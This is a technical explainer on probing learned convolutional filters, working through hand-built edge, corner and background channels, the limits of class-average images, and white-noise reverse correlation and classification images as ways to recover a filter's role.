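# Class-average images and structured noise as probes of learned convolutional filters

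## Filters, channels and what it means for one to have a role

A convolutional neural network passes an image through layers of small filters. Each filter slides over its input and produces a map of numbers, high where the input fits the filter and low elsewhere. Training, not an engineer, determines what each filter responds to, by adjusting the weights a little at a time until the network's answers are good enough. Researchers can therefore only find this out for a particular filter after training.

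One way to find out what role a filter has is to feed the trained network artificial images, called probes, and record which filters respond and where. A probe may be a class-average image, which is the pixel-by-pixel mean of all training images with one label, such as every handwritten 3. It may also be noise, made of random pixels that are either independent of one another or have some prescribed regularity, such as smoothness. Neuroscientists and psychophysicists developed much of this technique to study brains and human observers, whose wiring they could not read. We can read every weight in an artificial network, so the need for probes is less obvious and depends on some details of how filters work.

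### Convolution on a small image

A 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit is large enough to illustrate the ideas in this section. MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, uses this format (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). The original images were pure black and white. The preparation scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 box, which left grey levels along the outline, and then placed the digit's centre of mass at the centre of the 28 by 28 field (LeCun, *MNIST handwritten digit database*). Every digit therefore has a margin of blank paper around it. Ink has the value 1 and paper the value 0, and I(r, c) is the pixel in row r and column c, with rows counted downwards.

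A filter, or kernel, is a small array of weights w(i, j). For a 3 by 3 filter, i and j run from −1 to 1. At each position the layer multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixels under them, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, the bias:

z(r, c) = b + Σ w(i, j) · I(r + i, c + j)

Strictly speaking, this operation is correlation. Convolution in the mathematical sense first rotates the kernel by 180 degrees, and most image-processing libraries skip that step but keep the name (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). The difference does not matter for learned weights, since training would produce the rotated kernel instead, but it can reverse the sign of the output when the kernel is written by hand.

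The network then applies the ReLU to the sum z(r, c), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero: a(r, c) = max(0, z(r, c)). For one input image, the outputs at all positions form a feature map. A channel is the filter together with its bias and the map it produces.

A channel applies the same nine weights at every position, so a pattern that drives it in one place will drive it in any other. If the pattern moves two pixels to the right, so does the response. Birchfield's book, which is largely the work of an AI model but comes with running code, gives a small demonstration. Two networks learned to tell plus signs from circles near the middle of a 16 by 16 image and were then tested on shapes near the corners. Both had fitted the training images perfectly. In the test, the convolutional network, which ended by taking each channel's maximum over all positions, scored 100%,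 while a network with a separate weight for every pixel scored 73.3%.

At the border of a 28 by 28 image, a 3 by 3 filter extends past the edge, so it fits in only 26 by 26 positions. The usual remedy is zero padding, which surrounds the image with a frame of zeros and keeps the feature map at 28 by 28. Here zero means paper, so the frame looks like blank paper. If paper were 1 and ink 0, the frame would count as ink, and an edge filter would respond all along the margin. Subtracting the average brightness from the training images can cause the same problem, because zero is then a shade of grey.

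A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect its output. In the first layer, it is the 3 by 3 patch under the filter. A second 3 by 3 layer has a receptive field of 5 by 5 pixels, and each further one adds two pixels to the width. Pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of outputs, makes the receptive field grow faster. For example, a 3 by 3 layer, a 2 by 2 pooling step and another 3 by 3 layer give a receptive field of 8 by 8.

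### Three channels made by hand

The edge channel has the weights [-1, 0, 1] in a single row and no bias, so its output before the ReLU is the right-hand neighbour minus the left-hand neighbour. If ink fills the image from column 10 rightwards, the output is 1 at columns 9 and 10, where the right neighbour is ink and the left one is paper. Everywhere else the two neighbours agree and the output is 0. Across a vertical stroke three pixels wide, the outputs before the ReLU are 1, 1, 0, −1, −1. The ReLU turns these into 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, so the channel marks only the left sides of strokes.

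*Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) describes classical edge detection as a derivative filter followed by a threshold. A bias can serve as the threshold. With b = −0.5, the edge channel would output 0 for any brightness step smaller than 0.5.

The corner channel uses the outer product of [-1, 0, 1] with itself. Each weight is the product of a vertical and a horizontal difference weight, which gives the rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). Take an image that is itself a product of a vertical profile and a horizontal one, I(r, c) = u(r) · v(c). The sum then factorises:

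z(r, c) = [u(r + 1) − u(r − 1)] · [v(c + 1) − v(c − 1)]

For a long vertical edge, u is constant, so the first factor and the output are both 0, however strong the edge. For a horizontal edge, the second factor is 0, so the output is again 0. If ink fills only the lower right quadrant, both factors equal 1 around the corner point, and the channel outputs 1 on a two-by-two block of positions. Ink in only the upper left quadrant also gives 1, because both profiles fall and the product of two negative factors is positive. The other two corners give −1, which the ReLU sets to 0.

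The background channel has nine weights of −1/9 and a bias of +1. Its output is 1 minus the average ink in the patch, so it is 1 on blank paper and 0 on solid ink. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the output is never negative, so the ReLU has no effect.

The table lists the outputs of all three after the ReLU. At an edge or corner, the filter sits on the ink pixel at the boundary.

| Under the filter | Edge channel | Corner channel | Background channel |
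|---|---|---|---|
| Blank paper | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Solid ink | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge, ink to the right | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Vertical edge, ink to the left | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Horizontal edge, ink below | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Corner, ink to the lower right | 1 | 1 | 5/9 |

### Edges, corners and surrounds

The names of these channels become claims only once we say what each channel must respond to and what it must ignore. For edges and corners, we have had a good definition since the 1980s. *A Combined Corner and Edge Detector* (Harris and Stephens, 1988) builds on an earlier detector by Hans Moravec and defines edges and corners by how much the contents of a small window change when the window shifts slightly. On a flat patch, every shift changes little. On an edge, a shift along the edge changes little, but a shift across it changes a lot. At a corner, every shift changes a lot.

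They calculate this by applying the same [-1, 0, 1] filter horizontally to get a gradient X and vertically to get Y. They sum X², Y² and XY over the window and arrange the sums in a two-by-two matrix, whose eigenvalues measure the change along the two principal directions. One large eigenvalue indicates an edge, and two indicate a corner. For a window of nine equally weighted pixels around the boundary pixels of the table, the eigenvalues are 6 and 0 on the vertical edge, 5 and 3 at the corner, and 0 and 0 on blank paper.

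An edge channel must respond where brightness changes steeply in one direction, but not in uniform areas of ink or paper. Most learned edge channels also have a preferred orientation, and these must not respond to edges at right angles to it. A corner channel must respond where brightness changes in both directions within a small window, but not to straight edges of any orientation. The hand-made corner channel does not fully meet this requirement, since a diagonal edge also drives it to 1. Harris and Stephens' measure avoids this error because it multiplies gradients together before summing, which a single linear filter cannot do.

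A surround channel must respond to the area around an object but not to the object or its outline. (In neuroscience, "centre-surround" instead describes a receptive field whose middle and rim have opposite effects.) The simplest candidate is the background channel, which responds to paper and ignores solid ink, but still outputs a third or two thirds of its maximum at the outline. It also responds to an empty page, as would any filter with a 3 by 3 receptive field that responds to the paper around a digit, because the two look the same through so small a window. A channel that responded to the surroundings only when an object was present would have to be deeper in the network.

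All of these definitions concern images that nobody has shown the channel yet, which distinguishes a role from a caption. When a digit 1 is drawn as a plain bar in columns 13 to 15, the edge channel responds in columns 12 and 13. From this image alone, the channel could be detecting the digit 1, ink near column 13, paper close to ink, or the left side of a stroke. Moving the bar five columns rules out ink near column 13. A horizontal bar counts against paper close to ink, since the channel outputs 0 along the bar's long sides. Filling the right half of the page with ink produces a strong response without any digit, which counts against the digit 1. The left-side description predicted each of these results before the test, which is some evidence that it describes the channel's role, though a further image could still refute it.

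In a real network, the rival descriptions are more similar. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asked how anyone knows that a unit responding to photographs of dogs' heads is not a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a kind of fur that grows only on heads. He used an optimiser to construct the image that activates the unit most strongly. The result contained a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which favours the dog's head. Olah also said that machine learning had no tradition of evaluating such claims, so disagreement about them was unsurprising. *Curve Detectors* (2020) describes the same dispute, over whether units track properties of images that a person could put into words, and uses curves as a test case partly because artificial curves are easy to generate.

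### Reading the weights instead

A first-layer filter can also be studied by looking directly at its weights. Its inputs are the red, green and blue values of pixels, so the weights themselves form a small colour picture. Olah describes first-layer weights as "contextualized automatically" for this reason.

The best-known example is InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014 whose first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. In 2020 Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI sorted them into families, and according to a newsletter item on their work, Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, 85% fell into two: detectors for lines and detectors for contrasting colours. The line detectors are Gabor filters, which is to say stripes that fade out towards the rim. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives the formula

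G(x, y) = A · exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos((2π/λ)(x cos θ + y sin θ) − φ)

where θ sets the orientation of the stripes, λ their spacing, φ their offset and σ the size of the patch. With θ = 0 and φ = π/2 the cosine becomes a sine, and its values at x = −1, 0 and 1 are in the proportion −1 : 0 : 1 for any spacing above two pixels. The hand-made edge filter is a Gabor filter cut down to three samples.

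InceptionV1's versions are messier than the formula, perhaps because the network predates the methods that now help train early layers. They also tend to come in pairs in which one filter is the negative of the other. The pairs are useful because, after the ReLU, [-1, 0, 1] responds only to the left side of a stroke and [1, 0, −1] only to the right. Gorton (2024) studied the early layers again using sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as combinations of a larger set of features, and found that some previously unreadable channels outside the two families help to represent readable features.

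Not all networks have first-layer filters like InceptionV1's. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a later architecture, ResNet-34, on ordinary photographs, and its first-layer filters looked like high-frequency noise. They trained a second copy only on the outputs of a network trained on event-camera data, which record changes in brightness and so emphasise contours. Its filters were smooth and fell into single-colour, colour-opponent and Gabor-like types. But this copy classified only 53.5% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 73.9% for the first, so legible filters do not show that a network is better.

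*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found colour-opponent patches and no clear Gabor filters in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. The same description applied equally to a network with random weights, which is a problem for anyone who reads filters by eye. The study's score for Gabor-like structure was 1.99 after standard training and 1.73 with no training, with standard deviations of about 0.5.

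Even a clean picture of a channel's weights omits the bias. The background channel's weights appear as a uniform square. With a bias of +1 the channel responds to paper, but with a bias of 0 it outputs 0 for every possible digit. If the pipeline first subtracts the average brightness, paper becomes a negative number and the channel responds to it even with a bias of 0.

Filters beyond the first layer can't be drawn as a single picture. A 3 by 3 filter in the second layer with 64 input channels has 576 weights in 64 grids, and each grid can be interpreted only as far as its channel is understood. Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) describe several ways around this in *Visualizing Weights*. One is to compress the input channels into three and show those as colours. This reveals spatial structure but, they concede, shows little about what the weights do in the larger model. Another is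 to multiply the weights of successive layers, leaving out the ReLUs, to express a deep channel in terms of an earlier layer.

That second method can fail completely. Suppose a second-layer channel adds the outputs of the paired edge filters, [-1, 0, 1] and [1, 0, -1], after their ReLUs. The channel then computes the absolute difference between the two neighbours, so it detects vertical edges of either sign. But if the weights are multiplied through without the ReLUs, the two filters cancel to [0, 0, 0], which wrongly suggests that the channel does not depend on the image. Voss and colleagues report the same cancellation in InceptionV1 channels that detect the boundaries between objects. High-frequency texture excites these channels in some contexts and inhibits them in others, but the multiplied-out weights show almost no influence. In the toy channel, a single probe with the three-pixel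 bar exposes the error, because the output is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 instead of all zeros.

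## What a class-average image shows a filter, and what it hides

A bar is a good probe for someone who already suspects that a channel detects edges. A class-average image requires no such suspicion, because it comes straight from the training data. For a class with N training images, its value at each pixel is

M(r, c) = (1/N) Σ Iₙ(r, c)

MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, and the average for each digit looks like a blurred grey version of it. If we ignore the grey levels along the edges of strokes, M(r, c) is the share of images with ink at pixel (r, c). It is close to 1 where nearly every stroke passes, close to 0 in the margin, and in between where handwriting varies.

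### Feeding the average to the network

The experimenter averages the training images of each class, applies the same scaling as in training, and feeds each result to the network. They save every channel's feature map, ideally both before and after the ReLU, and compare the maps across classes. If a channel responds along the left side of the average 1 and the average 7 but nowhere in the margin, a reasonable first guess is that it detects the left sides of strokes.

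Subtracting one class's average from another's shows what distinguishes two similar digits, such as 3 and 8, but the result depends on whether we subtract the images or their feature maps. Where both averages have solid ink, the background channel outputs 0 for each. The difference image is 0 there, the same as blank paper, so the channel outputs 1. Subtracting the two feature maps before the ReLU avoids this error because the bias cancels. It also avoids feeding the network negative pixels, which were absent from its training data.

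Another baseline is the average of the whole training set. *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) gives a lemma about this image for logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. If the model is roughly right about two classes, its prediction is less confident at the overall mean than at either class mean. This is because the score at the overall mean is a weighted average of the scores at the two class means, so it lies between them. With classes of equal size and scores of +3 and −3, the overall mean scores 0, which gives a probability of 50%, compared with 95% for the correct class at either class mean. Averaging can also lower confidence within a single class if the class mixes two forms, such as sevens with and without a crossbar.

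### Before and after the ReLU

Before the ReLU, a first-layer output is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant. It therefore makes no difference whether we average the images first or the outputs afterwards:

b + Σ w(i, j) · M(r + i, c + j) = (1/N) Σ zₙ(r, c)

Here zₙ(r, c) is the output for the nth image. The equality is exact, for any filter and any class.

After the ReLU it becomes an inequality. The ReLU is a convex function, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function:

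max(0, mean of zₙ) ≤ mean of max(0, zₙ)

The response to the average image is thus smaller than the average response, or at best equal to it.

Averaging a class's images can completely hide a filter's response to them. Suppose half the images in a class have a vertical bar in columns 11 to 13, and the other half have it in columns 15 to 17. At column 14, the edge filter [-1, 0, 1] gives −1 for the first group and +1 for the second. The average image has two grey bars of strength 0.5, one on each side of column 14, so the filter gives 0 there. Yet its mean response over the real images, after the ReLU, is 0.5. The same is true of the reversed filter, [1, 0, −1].

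We can also calculate exactly how much of the mean response is lost by averaging the images first. Let P be the mean of the outputs before the ReLU with every negative value set to zero, and let Q be the mean size of the negative outputs with every positive value set to zero. The mean before the ReLU is P − Q, so the response to the average image is max(0, P − Q), while the mean response is P. The difference is the smaller of P and Q. It is zero when a channel's outputs have the same sign across the whole class and greatest when positive and negative outputs balance.

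A first-layer channel's mean response to a class's images at a given position is therefore at least as strong as its response to the class average there. But a channel that does not respond to the average may still respond strongly to half the images.

From the second layer on, the equality fails even before the ReLU. A second-layer channel also computes a weighted sum, but its inputs are first-layer outputs that have passed through a ReLU. When we feed in the average image, these inputs are at most their averages over the real images. If all the second-layer weights are positive, the channel's response to the average image is therefore at most its average response to the real images. Max pooling can lower the response in the same way, since the largest of several averages never exceeds the average of the largest values.

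Negative weights can reverse the error. At column 14, the channel that adds the two paired edge filters outputs 1 for every image in the split class and 0 for their average. A channel with weights of −1 on both edge filters and a bias of +1 outputs 0 for every image there and 1 for the average. Anyone who relied on the average would wrongly conclude that this second channel responds to the class at column 14.

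### Misalignment acts as blur

In most classes, the position of a stroke varies gradually instead of jumping between two places. Suppose that every image shows the same object T, shifted by s rows and t columns, and that p(s, t) is the share of images with that shift. The average is then

M(r, c) = Σ p(s, t) · T(r − s, c − t)

The average of many shifted copies of an image is one copy convolved with the distribution of the shifts, which blurs it. Averaging N images reduces independent pixel noise by a factor of √N, but a larger training set does not reduce the blur, which depends only on how widely the shifts spread.

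We can calculate how much each hand-made channel loses if the shifts are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, and independent in the two directions. The edge filter is centred on the average position of a long vertical edge. For a single image, it outputs 1 if the edge falls between its two outer pixels, within one pixel of the average position, and 0 otherwise. Its response to the average image is the share of images in which the edge falls within that range. One pixel is half a standard deviation, and 38% of a Gaussian distribution lies within half a standard deviation of its mean, so the response is 0.38.

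A corner has to be in the right place both horizontally and vertically. The corner channel's output is the product of a vertical and a horizontal difference, and the two shifts are independent, so it keeps 0.38 × 0.38, or about 0.15, of its full output. The background channel is far from the object and has blank paper under it however the object moves, so it keeps its full output of 1.

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of misalignment. On a single sharp image, each channel would output 1 in the position described.

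| Standard deviation of the shifts | Edge channel, on the edge | Corner channel, on the corner | Background channel, six pixels outside a straight edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 2 pixels | 0.38 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 4 pixels | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

Ranking channels by their response to class averages would therefore put surround channels first, edge channels second and corner channels last, even if all three types responded equally strongly to real images.

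For handwriting, the edge channel responds more weakly to the average image than the table suggests, because a pen stroke has two sides and blur mixes the rise on one side with the fall on the other. For a bar three pixels wide and shifts of 2 pixels, the strongest response to the average image is 0.28. A negative bias can remove the remaining response. With b = −0.5, the edge channel outputs 0.5 on every sharp edge but zero on the average, because 0.38 is below the threshold of 0.5.

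The Gabor filters in InceptionV1's first layer respond to stripes, and blur weakens fine stripes more than coarse ones. If the images in a class are shifted by Gaussian amounts with standard deviation σ, averaging them multiplies the contrast of stripes with spacing λ by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). For σ = 2 pixels, stripes 28 pixels apart keep 90% of their contrast, stripes 8 pixels apart keep 29%, and stripes 4 pixels apart keep less than 1%. A filter tuned to fine stripes will therefore hardly respond to a class average, even if it responds strongly to the individual images.

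A class-average image can be misleading even about the background channel. In the middle of the averaged three-pixel bar, averaging has lowered the ink to 0.55, and the channel outputs 0.49. This is its true mean response at that position, because its values before the ReLU are never negative, so the ReLU doesn't change them. But in the middle of any single bar, the channel outputs 0. The average image therefore makes it seem to fail the second half of the definition of a surround channel, which is that it ignores the object.

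### How much of a class survives in its mean

How badly this affects a real data set depends on how well its images line up, which can be roughly measured by using the class averages as a classifier. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, multiplied each test image pixel by pixel with each of the ten class averages, added up the products and chose the class with the largest sum. This classified 63.1% of MNIST test images correctly but only 28.69% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing on either data set.

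The most likely reason for the gap is that MNIST's images are better aligned than CIFAR-10's. MNIST's digits are all scaled and centred in the same way, whereas CIFAR-10's photographs show animals and vehicles in many positions, sizes and poses. Some objects are also darker than their background and others lighter, so their edges cancel in the average, as in the split class. Borji and Lin suggested alignment as a possible reason for a related result, in which averages of noise patterns looked like digits for an MNIST network but not like objects for a CIFAR-10 network.

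However, photographs are also harder to classify by almost any method, so we can't attribute all 34 percentage points to alignment. One could isolate the effect of alignment by shifting the MNIST digits at random before averaging them and measuring how much the accuracy falls.

The MNIST averages probably contain more information than the 63.1% accuracy suggests, because a plain sum of products favours averages with a lot of ink. Choosing the nearest average by squared distance corrects for this, because |x − M|² = |x|² − 2x·M + |M|², and the last term penalises inky averages. When Borji and Lin used the weights of a trained logistic regression as templates instead, accuracy rose to 83.8%, so better templates than the mean exist even for the crude sum-of-products rule. Their network with two convolutional layers reached 99.2%.

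They also fed the average digits to that network, which classified all ten correctly. When an average digit was mixed equally with white noise, the network classified it as the intended digit 84.2% of the time. With 30% average digit and 70% noise, this fell to 31.3%. The correct answers do not establish that the channels inside the network responded to the average digits as they do to real ones. The corner channels could be barely active and the answer still correct, if the remaining channels are enough to identify the digit.

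Researchers who study the statistics of scenes used average images long before this, and they chose their alignment deliberately. Antonio Torralba and Aude Oliva's *Statistics of Natural Image Categories* (2003) includes averages of many pictures from one category. For some of these, they centred every picture on an object, so that the average showed what usually surrounds it. Alignment determines which features stay sharp. Aligning MNIST digits on the top end of each stroke, for example, would make the corners there much clearer and everything else blurrier.

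Class averages almost fully explain how one kind of network classifies images. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced each training pixel with random noise with probability p, kept the labels correct and tested on clean images. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Their networks had three hidden layers of 128 units and no convolution. With 80% of the pixels replaced, test accuracy was still around 70% or higher on all three datasets. With around 90% replaced, it matched the accuracy of a classifier that picks the class whose average is most similar to the image.

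At p = 0.9, a pixel that has ink in half the images of a class differs by 0.05, on average, from one that never has ink. With 6,000 images, the random error in each average is only about 0.004, so the difference is still clear in the class average even though a single training image is close to useless.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues derive the rule for very wide networks without convolution. To a first approximation, the score for class i consists of a constant, a random term and a signal proportional to

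(1 − p) · Σ xₖ (mean of pixel k in class i − mean of pixel k overall)

where xₖ is pixel k of the test image. Subtracting the overall mean changes every class's score by the same amount, so it does not affect which class wins. Apart from the way they normalise the images, this is the same template rule that gave 63.1%. Networks can also learn templates that aren't averages: Stefan and Marius, in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*, describe a digit network that effectively compares its input with one particular 1 and its negative.

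Networks trained on clean images seem to use class averages mainly early in training. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how networks change during training, says that networks first learn differences between class means, then differences in covariance (how pixels vary together), and only later more complex regularities. Earlier researchers tested this order with synthetic images matched to each class's mean and covariance.

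*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) alters the training data so that all classes have the same mean, which makes comparing class averages useless for finding out what a network has learned. The study also equalised the covariances, and in some cases networks trained for many epochs on the altered data ended with a lower loss than on the original data. This is partly an artefact, since the procedure can introduce new information about the class into the more complex statistics. Still, the result shows that a network can learn to separate classes whose averages are the same.

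The mean of a class is the image with the smallest total squared distance to its members, and other criteria would give other merged images. Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, make a similar point about merging the weights of several trained networks. Gradient descent on the squared distance, with suitable step sizes, gives exactly the mean of the weights, while other optimisers give different results. Applied to images, one of these other optimisers might produce sharper edges than the mean, but the filter's response to the merged image would no longer exactly equal its average response to the class.

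### Averaging the responses instead

We can instead feed in the images one at a time and average the feature maps position by position. The ReLU then comes before the averaging, so nothing cancels. In the split class, the edge channel's average is now 0.5 at column 14. The method also works at any depth, because every layer receives its normal inputs.

It does not remove the blur, though, because the feature maps are as badly aligned as the images. With shifts of 2 pixels, the average map still reaches only 0.38 at the edge. To avoid the blur, we have to discard position before averaging, for example by keeping only the largest value in each map. Every sharp edge then contributes 1, wherever it lies.

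*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) presents a visualisation tool that discards position but does not average over the class. It reduces each feature map to one number and arranges the numbers in a grid with one row per channel and one column per image, with the columns grouped by class. A channel that responds to every image of one class appears as a stripe across that class's columns. The number can be the largest value in the map, the mean absolute value, the square root of the sum of squares or, by default, the sum of the absolute values above an automatically chosen threshold.

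Keeping the images separate shows differences that averaging hides. Suppose one channel responds with 1 to half the images of a class and 0 to the rest, while another responds with 0.5 to all of them. Their averages are identical, but in the grid the first channel has a broken stripe and the second an even one. The tool can reveal subgroups within a class for the same reason. Its users found that the pictures labelled "ox" in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, formed two clusters, one of musk oxen and one of bulls.

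Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues also compared the full feature maps position by position. Images of the same class were then almost as far apart as images of different classes, whereas the single numbers separated the classes clearly. One would expect this if misalignment dominated the position-by-position comparison.

But the single numbers leave out information we need to name a filter's role. The tool computes them before the ReLU, and three of the four options use absolute values. With those options, the filters [-1, 0, 1] and [1, 0, −1] get the same score on every image, even though one marks the left sides of strokes and the other the right. A strongly negative output also counts as activity, although the ReLU would set it to zero. The numbers also omit position, so a channel that responds to a digit can have the same score as one that responds to the paper around it. The user can see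 the position by clicking on a cell, which lays the feature map over the image.

This table compares the methods.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the class-average image | Position; sign before the ReLU | Responses that cancel; fine detail; differences between images |
| Average of the feature maps | Position; responses after the ReLU | Fine detail; differences between images |
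| One number per image, as in ChannelExplorer | Differences between images; strength of misaligned responses | Position; usually sign |

The overlays showed odd channels in a late layer of InceptionV3, a successor to InceptionV1. One always responded in the bottom left corner and another around the border, whatever the picture showed. Both were among the channels with no consistent pattern across classes. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues could remove the lowest-ranked 74% of channels without reducing the network's score on ImageNet. They caution that a channel that contributes little to the selected classes may still matter for others, and that the displays become hard to read beyond about 100 images per class.

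A class-average image would make the border channel seem more important than it is. The border is in the same place in every picture, so averaging does not blur it, and a reader could easily mistake the channel's response around the edge of the average for a response to the object's surroundings.

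## White noise and the average of the inputs a unit responds to

A class average combines images that share a label, whether or not a channel responded to them. Reverse correlation combines images according to the response instead. The experimenter feeds the network many random images, records one unit's output for each (a unit is a channel at a single position), multiplies each image by that output and averages the results. Images that left the unit at zero drop out, and images that produced a large output count most. If xₙ is the nth random image, with the mean brightness of the noise subtracted, and aₙ is the unit's output for it, the response-weighted average is

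A = (1/N) Σ aₙ · xₙ

The random images are usually white noise, in which every pixel varies independently and by the same amount. Few contain a recognisable edge, but a unit that responds to ink on the right and paper on the left will respond more strongly to images that happen to have slightly more ink on the right. Over thousands of images, this small excess adds up, while everything unrelated to the response averages out.

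### Neurons and human observers

Neurons respond in spikes, so a neuron's average is the mean of the stimuli that came just before each spike, which neuroscientists call the spike-triggered average. It differs from the formula above only in dividing by the number of spikes instead of the number of stimuli. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, applied it to retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. He showed isolated macaque retinas a flickering checkerboard of random colours. Because a neuron responds with a delay, its average is a short film of the stimulus leading up to a spike. For one cell, the frame 45 milliseconds before a spike had a bright spot with a faint darker ring around it. Frames more than about 200 milliseconds before the spike were grey, so light from that long ago no longer affected the cell.

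Chichilnisky then used the average to predict a cell's responses to new noise, which he presented repeatedly. On the tenth repeat, the prediction had a root-mean-square error of 0.384 spikes per 15-millisecond interval, almost as low as the 0.382 obtained by averaging the cell's own responses to the previous nine repeats. For a second cell, the prediction did somewhat worse, with an error of 0.499 compared with 0.465 for a long series of repeats. A claim about a unit's role needs this kind of test, although the new stimuli here were still noise of the same type.

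Ringach and Shapley (2004) review later versions of the method, including some that replace random pixels with patterns drawn at random from a smaller set. Experiments with these patterns showed that inhibition within the visual cortex helps make neurons selective for one orientation.

Psychologists arrived at the same idea by studying human errors. When someone has to detect a faint signal in noise, the noise sometimes resembles the signal and causes a wrong answer. *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* (Ahumada, 2001) traces the approach to hearing experiments in the 1960s and describes Ahumada's first visual version, from 1996. Ahumada served as the observer, and 1,600 times he viewed two short horizontal lines side by side under noise and judged whether the right line was level with the left one or a pixel higher.

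To analyse such an experiment, we sort the noise patterns by signal and answer. Let n̄₁₂ be the average of the noise on trials where the image contained signal 1 and the observer answered 2, and so on for the other three combinations. The classification image is

c = (n̄₁₂ + n̄₂₂) − (n̄₁₁ + n̄₂₁)

Bright pixels in c made an answer of 2 more likely, and dark pixels an answer of 1. An ideal observer would look only at the right-hand line, since the left one never moved, but Ahumada's classification image had significant weights on both sides. He was apparently comparing the two lines, presumably because he was unsure exactly where on the screen they were.

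Ahumada proved that if an observer multiplies the image by a fixed template, sums the products and compares the sum with a threshold, each of the four noise averages is a multiple of the template. The averages from wrong answers show the template most clearly. If an observer errs on 10% of the trials with one signal, the average noise on those errors is nine times as strong as on the correct trials. Because it comes from a ninth as many trials, its random error is three times as large, so the template stands out three times as clearly.

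People also answer differently when they see the same noisy image twice. This inconsistency makes the averages fainter without changing their shape. A trained network normally gives the same answer every time, which avoids this loss, and the experimenter can run millions of trials on it. According to Richard Murray's review *Classification images* (2011), vision researchers have since added statistical tests, versions for tasks with more than two possible answers, and ways to reduce the number of trials.

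### Why the average has the shape of the filter

The central result is easiest to derive for a first-layer unit. Its output is max(0, w·x + b), where x is the patch of noise under the filter and w·x is the sum of the nine products of weights and pixels. The pixels are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance s².

If we treat the nine pixel values as the coordinates of a point, Gaussian white noise is equally dense in every direction. Chichilnisky's proof uses this symmetry. If we draw the weights w as an arrow from the origin, every patch x has an equally likely mirror image x* on the opposite side of the arrow. Both patches have the same sum of products with w, so the unit gives them the same output. When we add x and x*, the parts at right angles to the arrow cancel and leave a multiple of w. All patches come in such pairs, so the average is also a multiple of w.

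This argument works for any unit whose output depends only on w·x. For a ReLU we can also calculate the multiple. Let |w| be the length of the arrow and u = w·x/|w| the position of the patch along it. The rest of the patch is independent of u and averages to zero, so only the part along w contributes:

A = (w/|w|) · mean of [u · max(0, |w|u + b)]

For a Gaussian u with variance s², integration by parts shows that the mean of u · f(u) equals s² times the mean slope of f. Here the slope is |w| whenever the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Its mean is |w| times the probability that the unit is active, which gives

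A = s² · w · P(unit is active)

The unit responds with probability Φ(b/(s|w|)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The bias b affects the average image only through this probability, so it makes the image fainter or stronger without changing its shape.

For the edge filter [-1, 0, 1], |w| is √2. With s = 1 and no bias, the unit is active on half of the patches, and the average is [-0.5, 0, 0.5]. With b = −2, the unit is active on about 8% of patches, and the average is [-0.08, 0, 0.08].

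Since the average has the same shape for every bias, a picture of it does not show the bias, and neither does a picture of the weights. Chichilnisky recovers the missing part in a second step. He computes each stimulus's sum of products with the average, groups stimuli with similar sums, and plots the mean response of each group. For the edge filter with b = −2, the plot would stay at zero until the right-hand pixel exceeded the left-hand one by 2 and then rise in a straight line.

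The mean brightness of the noise also matters. Raising the mean from 0 to m is equivalent to adding m times the sum of the weights to the bias. The edge filter's weights sum to zero, so its response doesn't change. The background channel's weights sum to −1, and with a bias of 0 the channel never responds to a digit. Because half the pixels in noise centred on 0 are negative, this noise still activates the channel half the time and produces a clean dark square. With noise centred on 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the channel would not respond, just as it doesn't respond to real digits.

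Chichilnisky notes that many experimenters use binary noise, where each pixel is either black or white. The symmetry argument fails for binary noise because it is not equally dense in all directions. The average still has the right shape if the unit is linear or is a ReLU with no bias, but with a bias the shape can be wrong. For example, if a filter has weights 1 and 2 and each pixel is −1 or +1, the average with b = 0 is [0.5, 1], which has the right proportions. With b = −2, the unit responds only when both pixels are +1, so the average is [0.25, 0.25] and the two weights look equal.

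### How many random images it takes

The average of N patches also contains random error. At a pixel where the filter has zero weight, the true average is 0, and the typical error is s times the square root of (mean of a²)/N. The table gives the number of patches needed to reduce this error to a tenth of the height of the edge filter's outer weights when s = 1.

| Bias | Probability that the unit is active | Patches needed | Patches among them that activate the unit |
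|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 400 | 200 |
| −2 | 0.079 | 920 | 72 |
| −4 | 0.0023 | 14,000 | 33 |
| −6 | 0.000011 | 1.6 million | 18 |

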